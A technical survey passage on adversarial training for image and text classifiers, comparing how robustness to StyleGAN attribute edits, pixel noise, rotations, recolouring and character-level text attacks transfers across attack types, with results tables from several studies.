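StyleGAN builds a picture from two sets of numbers, the style variables and the noise variables. The style variables control visible properties, and their effect depends on which layer of the generator they enter. In pictures of bedrooms, the early layers set the viewpoint, the middle layers set the furniture, and the late layers set the colours and materials. The noise variables are grids of random values that the generator adds to its internal values at every layer. Changing them affects only fine detail, and people barely notice the difference.

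Generative Adversarial Training searches over both sets. It starts from a picture that StyleGAN makes from a random seed, so there is no need to find the code of a real photograph first. The search then picks the label $\ell$ that the classifier considers least likely for this picture, and repeats two updates:

$$s^{t+1} = s^t - \mu_s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(\theta, G(s^t, n^t), \ell)\right)$$

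$$n^{t+1} = n^t - \mu_n \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_n L(\theta, G(s^t, n^t), \ell)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the style, $n$ the noise, $G$ the generator, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_n$ the step sizes. Because $L$ is the loss for a wrong label, the minus signs push the classifier towards an error. AGAT's update has the same sign but uses the loss for the correct label, so it pushes the classifier towards the correct answer.

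The search stops once the classifier errs, and training uses only pictures that fool it within ten steps. This step limit is the only limit on the change. With the step sizes for LSUN, a large collection of scene and object photographs, ten steps can move each style value by at most 0.04 and each noise value by at most 2. The search changes only a couple of neighbouring layers at a time to make the edits more varied. The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures.

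The edits seem to leave the correct label unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 attacked pictures to three people, and the majority answer matched the correct label for 99.2% of the pictures.

### Accuracy under the unseen attacks

The main test uses a classifier that sorts LSUN photographs into ten kinds of scene. The recolouring attack changes colours throughout the picture, and the spatial attack warps it slightly by moving pixels. The perceptual attack can make any change that looks small to the eye, as measured by a neural network. For comparison, Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on each of these attacks and on PGD. They also included AdvProp, which trains on pixel attacks but normalises clean and attacked images separately.

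| Training | Unaltered (%) | Style and noise search (%) | PGD (%) | Spatial (%) | Recolouring (%) | Perceptual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Training | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| AdvProp | 89.4 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 3.5 |
| Spatial | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
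| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

The comparison doesn't include a plain classifier. The classifiers trained on spatial and recolouring attacks never scored above 7.3% under an attack they hadn't trained on, and a plain classifier would probably do about as badly. Generative Adversarial Training therefore seems to have gained at least 25 points against every unseen attack. It also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 88.9% to 89.5%.

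Perceptual training is the only method that comes close to Generative Adversarial Training on unseen attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues report mean accuracies on these attacks of 42.1% for Generative Adversarial Training, their own method, and 36.5% for perceptual training, but the two means cover different attacks because each excludes the attack used to train that classifier. On the three attacks that were new to both (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the means are 46.5% and 43.0%, and most of the difference comes from recolouring. Generative Adversarial Training has a larger advantage on unaltered photographs, where its accuracy is 17 points higher.

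### How strong were the test attacks?

Poursaeed and colleagues don't give the size limits or the number of steps for any of the four unseen attacks, so these accuracies are hard to interpret. They also don't report adapting the attacks to their defence, for example by searching over style, noise and pixels together.

The original work on perceptual training gives some idea of how strong the perceptual attack was. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure the difference between two pictures as

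$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the internal values of an image classifier when it processes $x$, after normalisation. This distance agreed well with people's judgements of whether two pictures differed. Laidlaw and colleagues then built two attacks that stay within a limit on $d$. One takes steps and projects back inside the limit, as PGD does, while the other adds a penalty for exceeding it, as CW does.

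The penalty version is much stronger. Across CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, perceptually trained classifiers scored between 13% and 31% under the projection version, but at most 9.8% under the penalty version. The perceptually trained classifier scored 30.1% in the LSUN test, so Poursaeed and colleagues probably used the projection version or a small limit, though the datasets differ too much to be sure. Generative Adversarial Training's score of 28.9% might fall to a few per cent under the penalty version.

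The PGD result also needs a stronger test, because classifiers that resist PGD usually lose accuracy on unaltered images. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, every CIFAR-10 classifier that scored above 20% under pixel attacks lost at least 8 points on unaltered images. Generative Adversarial Training lost none. This may be a real advantage of training on realistic pictures, but a PGD attack with too few steps would give the same result. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for their pixel tests, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running it on the LSUN classifier would help settle the question.

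Poursaeed and colleagues presented the method at ICCV, a large computer vision conference, in 2021. No published replication is known.

### What happens without the noise variables

In the closest separate test, Lin and colleagues trained on attacks that changed StyleGAN's style code but not its noise variables, which left only 0.25% accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255. Generative Adversarial Training also changes the noise variables, which may explain why its accuracy was so much higher, at 39.4%. At the generator's last layers, these variables add a separate value at each position of a fine grid, which is much closer to pixel noise than a change of furniture is. Generative Adversarial Training is therefore only partly attribute-based, and its resistance to PGD may come from the noise variables. AGAT's partial resistance to PGD on CelebA may have a similar cause, since its smile editor leaves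 small errors all over the face.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The two experiments also used different photographs and networks, and perhaps different noise limits. Training one classifier on style changes alone and another on noise changes alone would test it, but Poursaeed and colleagues report no such comparison.

Training on the style code had some use against unseen attacks, however. Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers against seven other attacks. In the fog and snow attacks, the attacker chooses a weather pattern that causes errors. The elastic attack warps the picture, the Gabor attack adds striped patterns, and the JPEG attack changes the values that JPEG compression stores. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks change pixels but limit the total change across the picture instead of the largest change to any one pixel.

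| Attack | Plain (%) | Trained on PGD (%) | Trained on code changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 1.20 | 50.32 | 48.74 |
| Snow | 0.06 | 46.39 | 28.38 |
| Fog | 0.03 | 19.76 | 22.39 |
| ℓ1 | 0.00 | 21.21 | 14.67 |
| ℓ2 | 1.70 | 41.98 | 5.92 |
| Gabor | 0.03 | 50.43 | 5.19 |
| JPEG | 0.00 | 10.23 | 0.49 |

Code training helped most against warping, snow and fog, which alter broad features of a scene, much as style changes do. It gave little protection against stripes, JPEG changes and ℓ2 noise. A stronger search during training improved protection against unseen attacks. When Lin and colleagues trained with one gradient step per picture instead of five, accuracy was only 11.12% under fog and 13.82% under snow.

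PGD training did better on six of the seven attacks, including warping and snow, which don't look like pixel noise. This is some evidence against the idea that training protects against only one kind of change. But the attacks were fairly mild, and a slight warp changes most pixels only a little, so it may fall partly within the changes that PGD training covers.

### Changing the subject of a review

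Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) study the same question for text in *CAT-Gen*. They attack a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative. The attack changes the product category, an attribute that shouldn't affect the label. For example, a positive review of a kitchen knife might become a positive review of a phone case.

CAT-Gen needs three stages to make such edits:

1. An encoder turns a review into a code, and a decoder learns to rebuild the review from the code and its category.
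2. The decoder then learns to write for a different category. A separate classifier checks whether the new text fits that category, and its gradient guides the decoder. Choosing a word is a yes-or-no step with no gradient, so during training the decoder outputs a weighted blend of words instead.
3. To attack a review, the program writes a version for every other category and keeps the one with the highest loss:

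$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a} L(\theta, x_{a'}, y)$$

Here $x_{a'}$ is the review rewritten for category $a'$, and $y$ is the original label. With ten categories, there are only nine versions to search.

The edits don't always preserve the label. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, the phrase "only switched because" in a positive review becomes "only problem because". A reader could reasonably find the new version less positive, so the classifier may not be wrong to change its answer.

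Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen with TextFooler and NL-adv, two attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. They collected examples from each attack that had fooled a classifier, added some to the training data, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Added to training | Unaltered (%) | CAT-Gen examples (%) | NL-adv examples (%) | TextFooler examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9 | 49.3 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
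| CAT-Gen | 92.4 | 92.5 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| NL-adv | 92.2 | 51.2 | 94.6 | 86.4 |
| TextFooler | 92.7 | 52.7 | 88.6 | 89.5 |

Training on category changes raised accuracy on category changes by 43 points and had no measurable effect on the word replacements. Training on TextFooler removed a third of the errors on NL-adv, which also replaces words. Training on NL-adv changed accuracy on TextFooler by only 1.7 points, which could be chance with 1,000 examples.

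The test is easier than a real attack because the examples were fixed in advance. They had all fooled the original classifier, but retraining the same kind of network on the same data raised accuracy on the two word-replacement sets from zero to more than 80%. A new attack on each retrained classifier would probably find many more errors. The 92.5% for CAT-Gen therefore shows that the classifier learned to handle rewrites of this type, but an attacker might still find others that fool it.

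### Character changes in spam messages

Two newer studies test more directly whether training against one text attack protects against others. Their attacks change characters or wording rather than attributes, so the results apply to attribute training only by analogy.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT, a language model, to detect spam text messages. They then retrained it with examples of two attacks, one that inserts a visible letter into a word and one that inserts invisible characters. They tested this version on seven attacks it hadn't seen, and compared it with a version trained on all nine.

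| Unseen attack | Plain (%) | Trained on two attacks (%) | Trained on all nine (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Similar symbol, such as 0 for o | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
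| Look-alike letter from another alphabet | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same class as letter insertion, and the last two in a different class because they exploit how computers encode text. The gap is at most 2.3 points for attacks in the same class as letter insertion, but 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 for look-alike letters. They conclude that adversarial training generalises within a class of attacks but much less well outside it.

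The small gaps are weak evidence for this, because plain BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages in the first five rows, which left little room for improvement. A more informative measure is the share of full training's improvement that training on the two attacks alone achieved. That share was about two-thirds for look-alike letters (38 of 58 points) and for reordering, but only half for spaces, which are supposed to be in the same class. The figure for spaces may be noise, since it rests on a handful of messages from a test set of about 300, but the transfer to look-alike letters was large.

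The attack classes are also debatable. Reordering inserts invisible control characters that make the phone display text in a different order. The training included invisible characters, so reordering may be closer to the training attacks than Salman and colleagues assume, which would explain reordering's smaller gap.

### Rewording in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that label Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral. They retrained five language models on paraphrased sentences, on sentences translated into English and back, or on examples from all attack families. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that each attack changed, averaged over the five models and four datasets, so lower is better.

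| Attack | Trained on paraphrases (%) | Trained on back-translations (%) | Trained on all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| Single-word swap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

BAE replaces words with suggestions from a language model. It remained by far the strongest attack whatever the training.

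Training on back-translations protected slightly better against paraphrases than training on paraphrases did, and it also did better against both TextFooler and BAE. Some overlap in protection is unsurprising because paraphrasing and back-translation both rewrite whole sentences, but these results show no special benefit from training on the attack used in the test.

The differences are too small to support much more than that. Ahmed and colleagues trained each model only once per method, and the methods never differ by more than 4.5 points. The choice of language model mattered far more, with BAE succeeding 40.2% of the time against one and 64.2% against another. Ahmed and colleagues claim that training on one attack lowers the success of others, but they didn't test versions without this training in the same way. The table therefore compares the three kinds of training but doesn't show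 how much any of them helped.

### Does protection follow the kind of change?

In most of these results, training protects against attacks that make the same kind of change as the training attack. This rule is incomplete because training on one attack often protects against a second, but not the reverse. The next table compares classifiers trained on pixel attacks with classifiers trained on recolouring or spatial attacks. The first two rows come from Laidlaw and colleagues and the third from Poursaeed and colleagues.

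| Images | Pixel-trained, under recolouring (%) | Recolouring-trained, under pixel attack (%) | Pixel-trained, under spatial attack (%) | Spatially trained, under pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 37.5 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| LSUN | 37.9 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Pixel training protected well against recolouring on all three datasets, but recolouring training gave little or no protection against pixel attacks. A likely reason is that a faint recolouring is also a small change to every pixel, so pixel training covers many of the changes a recolouring attack can make. Most pixel noise isn't a recolouring, because it changes neighbouring pixels of the same colour in different ways. Pixel and spatial attacks overlap less, and training against either one did little to protect against the other.

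The rule therefore works better if it refers to overlap between sets of changes. Training on a large set of changes protects against an attack whose changes fall mostly within that set. This is a weaker form of the guarantee that a perfect solution to the min-max problem would give.

Perceptual training can protect a classifier against attacks not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their perceptual attack succeeded on nearly all the ImageNet images where an ℓ2 or spatial attack did. On CIFAR-10, one perceptually trained classifier had 28.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 64.5% under a spatial attack and 67.5% under recolouring, without training on any of them. The plain classifier's accuracy was below 1% on all three. But training against such a large set of changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.8% to 71.6%.

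A test of a classifier with a certified defence also fits this pattern. The defence guarantees a certain accuracy against small ℓ2 pixel changes, and Poursaeed and colleagues tested it with pictures from their own attack, whose changes can be much larger. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% when the attack changed the noise variables and to 21.7% when it changed the style. The noise edits, which are closer to the changes the defence was built for, did less damage, but that may be because they are smaller.

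Overlap between the training and test attacks doesn't fully explain these results. Under the spatial attack, the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifier did better than the classifier trained on that attack, which scored 53.9%. If only overlap mattered, the classifier trained on the test attack should be hard to beat. The spam detector's improvement on look-alike letters is also hard to explain by overlap, because neither training attack replaces any letters. The detector may have learned to rely less on the exact spelling of individual words, which would help against many kinds of character change.

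It is also hard to predict which changes will affect a network similarly. To a person, replacing an "o" with a zero and replacing an "a" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter are the same trick, and the Cyrillic letter is harder to notice. But plain BERT caught 96.4% of messages with the first change and 41.3% with the second. The same problem occurs with images. DiffPrivate and BoundStyle both edit faces, but much of StyleAT's protection against DiffPrivate depended on the pixel noise that Shapira and colleagues added to its training.

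## Can one model resist both attribute edits and pixel noise?

If training mostly protects against changes like those it used, the obvious remedy is to train on both attribute edits and pixel noise. A network trained this way resists both far better than one trained on either alone, but it usually resists each somewhat less than a network trained only on that one, and it loses some clean accuracy. It also does worse when the attacker makes both changes to the same image. Most of the evidence comes from edits that a formula can make, such as rotations and colour shifts. The main exceptions are the joint training by Gao and colleagues and StyleAT's pixel loss, which both involve learned editors.

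### Three training objectives

Suppose the developer knows of $n$ attacks. Attack $i$ turns an image $x$ into $A_i(x,\delta)$, where the setting δ could be an angle or a pattern of noise and has to stay within a permitted set $S_i$. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives. One averages the losses from all the attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, A_i(x,\delta), y)\right]$$

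The other trains on whichever attack does the most damage to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, A_i(x,\delta), y)\right]$$

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, applies all the attacks to the same image in sequence. Let π be the order in which they run, and let $\delta_k$ be the setting used at step $k$. Starting from $x_0 = x$, each step edits the result of the one before:

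$$x_k = A_{\pi(k)}(x_{k-1},\, \delta_k)$$

The network then trains on the image that comes out of the last step:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\pi,\,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L(\theta, x_n, y)\right]$$

A small invented example shows why the sequence matters. A classifier with two classes gives a digit a score of 2, where the score is the correct class's logit minus the other's, and it errs when the score falls below zero. Suppose the effects of noise and rotation on the score simply add up:

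| What the attacker uses | Noise lowers the score by | Rotation lowers it by | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the noise limit | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All of the rotation limit | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of each limit | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| All of both limits | 1.8 | 1.5 | −1.3 |

The classifier resists either attack alone but not the two together. Its loss averages 0.54 over the two single attacks and is 0.60 for the worse one, but reaches 1.54 under the full combination. Training on either the average or the worse single-attack loss would use only versions of this digit that the classifier already gets right.

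Half of each limit is enough here because the first few degrees of rotation cause most of the drop in the score. If half the rotation had lowered the score by only 0.75, the digit would have kept a score of 0.35.

### Why the two kinds of robustness might conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model, no classifier can do well against both pixel noise and small rotations or shifts. Each picture in the model has many weak features and one strong feature, which is usually close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each weak feature averages only +η or −η, depending on the class, and varies randomly by far more than that. A classifier can still use the weak features by adding them up, which partly cancels their random variation. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, for example, the strong feature alone and the sum of the weak ones can each identify the class 97.7%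 of the time.

A pixel attacker with ε = 0.04 can shift every weak feature far enough to reverse its average. Their sum then predicts the right label only 2.3% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes. A rotation or shift rearranges the features instead. This loses no information from the weak features, which are statistically alike, but it moves the strong feature to a new position, where it is hard to pick out from the others. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist noise but ignore it to resist rotations and shifts.

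If the attacker can move the strong feature to $N$ positions, the average error under the two attacks is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which for large $N$ is hardly better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. A handwritten digit is a shape spread over many pixels, and a network can learn to recognise it in several positions. The theorem explains how a conflict could arise, but only experiments can show how large that conflict is for real images.

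### How large the trade-off is

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on PGD noise, on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and on both. The noise limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. The "no trade-off" rows give the best scores one network could get if it resisted each attack as well as a network trained on that attack alone.

| Images | Training | Average of the two attacks (%) | Worse attack for each image (%) |
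|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | noise only | 45.8 | 0.2 |
| | rotations and shifts only | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| | both, averaged | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| | both, worst attack | 87.6 | 83.8 |
| | *no trade-off* | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise only | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| | rotations and shifts only | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| | both, averaged | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| | both, worst attack | 72.4 | 65.7 |
| | *no trade-off* | 76.8 | 71.0 |

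Training on both attacks recovers most of the accuracy that a model trained on only one loses against the other. The remaining gap is 5 to 8 points in the last column, much smaller than the theorem might suggest. Clean accuracy on MNIST was only slightly lower with worst-attack training (98.9%) than for a plain network (99.4%).

Two details suggest that part of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the training rather than the images. First, the networks trained on both attacks classified every training image correctly, so their only difficulty was generalising to new images. Second, the rotated images have black corners, which are easy to detect. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could send images with black corners to the network trained only on rotation and the rest to the network trained only on noise, and so reach the best possible average. That system would be useless against a joint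 attack, though, because an image that was both rotated and noisy would probably go to the rotation network, which gets nothing right under noise.

They also tested attackers who split their limits, for example by using 30% of the rotation range and 70% of the noise. For the networks trained on the worst attack, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the limits between two kinds of pixel noise lowered a similar CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 3 points. An attacker allowed both limits in full, like the one Gao and colleagues studied, can do everything the splitting attacker can and more, so accuracy against a competent version of that attacker could only be lower.

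### Random rotations and forgetting

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off for random rotations in *Can we have it all?*. The table shows a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255 and, separately, after one random rotation of up to 180 degrees in either direction. An arrow means one kind of training followed the other.

| Training | Unaltered (%) | PGD (%) | Random rotation (%) |
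|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| PGD | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| PGD → rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations → PGD | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Gradual version of the same | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Rotations → gradual version | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training on one attack after the other doesn't work, because the network loses all its resistance to the first. For example, fine-tuning a PGD-trained network on attribute edits alone could remove all its resistance to pixel noise.

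Adding PGD noise to rotated training images makes a model robust to both rotations and pixel noise, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images to 54.6%, 25 points below PGD training alone. Kamath and colleagues recovered about half of this loss by starting with small rotations and faint noise and increasing both during training. Raising the noise gradually seems to matter more than widening the rotations gradually. Accuracy was 62.2% with gradual noise and full rotations from the start, compared with 58.1% with gradual rotations and full noise from the start.

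These drops are much larger than those in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, probably because the noise limit is twice as high and the rotations go six times as far. Kamath and colleagues also found that widening the training rotations steadily reduced resistance to noise, and strengthening the training noise steadily reduced resistance to rotation.

Their theorem is a weaker argument than the experiments. In it, a strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and a classifier with spatial accuracy of at least $1-\eta$ can have adversarial accuracy of at most

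$$1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

For 95% spatial accuracy, the limit is 37% when $p$ is 0.6 but 89% when $p$ is 0.9, so the theorem rules out very little if the strong feature is reliable.

### Training on sequences of changes

Hsiung and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the trade-off results. They train on images that have gone through six changes in a row:

- any change of hue
- saturation between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original
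- contrast in the same range
- brightness up or down by 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale
- rotation by up to 10 degrees
- pixel noise of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet.

All of these changes have exact formulas. The attack takes several gradient steps on one change's setting, keeps the result, and then does the same for the next change. It can also search for a damaging order. It gives each component attack a weight for every position in the sequence and blends their outputs according to those weights. It then adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the blended image and converts them into a single order. The developer starts from a network already trained on pixel noise, because Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable.

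The last two columns give accuracy when the attacker applies the five attribute edits, or all six changes, and searches for the order.

| Images | Training | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack, noise only (%) | Five edits (%) | All six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| | PGD | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| | Composite | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | Plain | 76.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
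| | PGD | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| | Composite | 60.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Composite training greatly improves robustness to the edits. On CIFAR-10, it added 45 points to the PGD-trained network's accuracy under the five edits and 18 points under the full sequence of six changes. The trade-off remains, though, as accuracy under noise alone fell by 7 or 8 points on both datasets. Under the full sequence, the network still classifies only about one image in five correctly on CIFAR-10 and one in eight on ImageNet.

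The search during training helped, though random edits alone accounted for much of the gain. As a control, Hsiung and colleagues edited the training images once at random and then trained a noise-resistant network on them with pixel noise. Under the five edits, accuracy rose from 8.1% for the original noise-resistant network to 47.5% with random edits and 66.7% with composite training, so random edits accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Under all six changes, the corresponding accuracies were 1.5%, 9.8% and 21.9%, and random edits accounted for less than half of the gain.

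The true worst-case accuracy could be lower than the table shows. The attack uses gradient steps to optimise one change at a time, and Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods don't reliably find the worst rotations. But the attack did beat a grid search over the five edits, and it was weaker when it optimised all the settings at once. It also covers only a narrow range of rotations.

### Adding new attacks to a defended model

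A developer may learn about an attack only after releasing a network. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, start with a network trained against one attack and fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever another appears. To reduce forgetting, they add a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits $h(x)$:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}} \|h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)\|_2\right]$$

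Here $\tilde{x}$ can be any version of the image $x$ that the attacker can produce, and the average is over the training images. The reasoning is that if neither of two attacks can move the logits far, the losses under the two attacks can't differ much. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between the losses is at most a constant times the sum of the two movements, plus a term for sampling error.

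In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network first learns to resist ℓ2 noise. The developer then adds a spatial attack that warps the image, ℓ∞ noise and a recolouring attack, one after another. Fine-tuning only on the ℓ∞ noise cut accuracy under the spatial attack from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty, and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

The better approach also keeps training on the older attacks, choosing one known attack per batch and favoring those that cause more errors. The table compares it with training from scratch on all four attacks.

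| Training | Unaltered (%) | Average of four attacks (%) | Worst of four (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise only | 91.2 | 36.3 | 1.2 | 9 |
| ℓ2 noise only, with penalty | 89.4 | 54.4 | 31.3 | 17 |
| Attacks added in turn | 86.6 | 54.4 | 29.4 | 16 |
| Attacks added in turn, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 27 |
| From scratch, losses averaged | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 52 |
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61 |
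| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13 |

Adding attacks one at a time gave the best average, but training from scratch on the worst attack did 2.5 points better when the attacker could choose which attack to use. The higher average also seems specific to CIFAR-10, since training from scratch did better on the two other datasets.

The most surprising result is in the second row, where a network trained with the penalty on ℓ2 noise alone reached 31.3% accuracy under the worst of four attacks, three of which it had not been trained on. Adding those three attacks to the training raised accuracy by less than 4 points. The penalty may therefore matter more than the later fine-tuning, at least for these attacks. Against a wider set of twelve attacks, a network trained on ℓ2 noise with half the penalty had a worst-case accuracy of only 5.9%, compared with 0.1% without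 the penalty.

Weak tests could also explain some of this gain. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the noise but only 20 gradient steps for warping and recolouring. Training can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust. Tramèr and Boneh saw this on MNIST, where a network trained on three kinds of noise scored 75.7% under PGD with an ℓ2 limit, but 56.0% once they added other attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

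The twelve attacks include warping, recolouring, snow and several synthetic patterns, but none uses a learned attribute editor. No test combines two attacks on the same image.

### Does a better starting network help?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines how much robustness to changes not seen in training depends on the network and the training method. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using two loss functions and three fine-tuning schedules, for 1,440 combinations in total. It trained every combination against ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255, then tested it on unaltered images, on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise, and on random corruptions such as blur, snow and contrast changes.

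Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the popularity of attention-based designs. Networks already trained to resist attacks were the best choice when little computing was available for fine-tuning. TRADES was the better loss function. It penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its noisy version, similar to the penalty used by Dai and colleagues.

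These findings may not carry over to attribute attacks. The study changed brightness and contrast, which are attributes in a loose sense, but it changed them at random. It didn't use a learned editor, search for attribute edits that fool the model, or test joint attacks.

Other recent methods try to avoid the compromise inside a single network, so far only for pixel noise:

- **Merging specialists.** Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train separate copies of a network on clean images, ℓ∞ noise and ℓ2 noise. They repeatedly average the copies' parameters and give each copy the average as a new starting point. A developer could add a copy for attribute edits, but the method's three published versions don't include one.
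- **Telling the network what to expect.** Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give the network the noise limit as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% under PGD at 8/255, while ordinary PGD training at that limit reached 84.1% and 43.1%.

The second approach depends on what the defender knows about the noise limit, which an attacker won't disclose. Hou and Liu report that their network also handles mismatched limits. However, it failed in one setting, Tiny-ImageNet with a larger network, where it scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a specialist.

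### What it costs in practice

Each extra attack slows training. Averaging the losses and picking the worst attack both require running all $n$ attacks on each image, so the attack computation grows in proportion to $n$. Four attacks of ten steps each take 40 steps per image for each weight update. Composite training needs a similar number, with seven steps for each of six changes. On ImageNet, it took Hsiung and colleagues about three days on 64 GPUs. Searching for the order in which to apply the changes raised the CIFAR-10 training time from 16 to 28 hours on eight GPUs and improved accuracy under all six changes by 3 points.

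Running one random attack per batch is much faster. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, it took 13 hours instead of 61, but lost about 7 points in the worst case. A learned editor would add to the training time of any of these methods, since a generator such as StyleGAN has to redraw the image at every attack step.

The loss of clean accuracy ranged from half a point in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments to 26 points for Kamath and colleagues' best combination of full rotations and noise. Much of the loss comes from pixel training. Hsiung and colleagues' composite training lost 13 points on CIFAR-10, and pixel training alone accounted for 8 of them.

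As with any attribute training, the developer also has to specify each attack and its range in advance. Continual training can add an attack later, but only after someone discovers it, and the released network stays vulnerable during the hours of fine-tuning.
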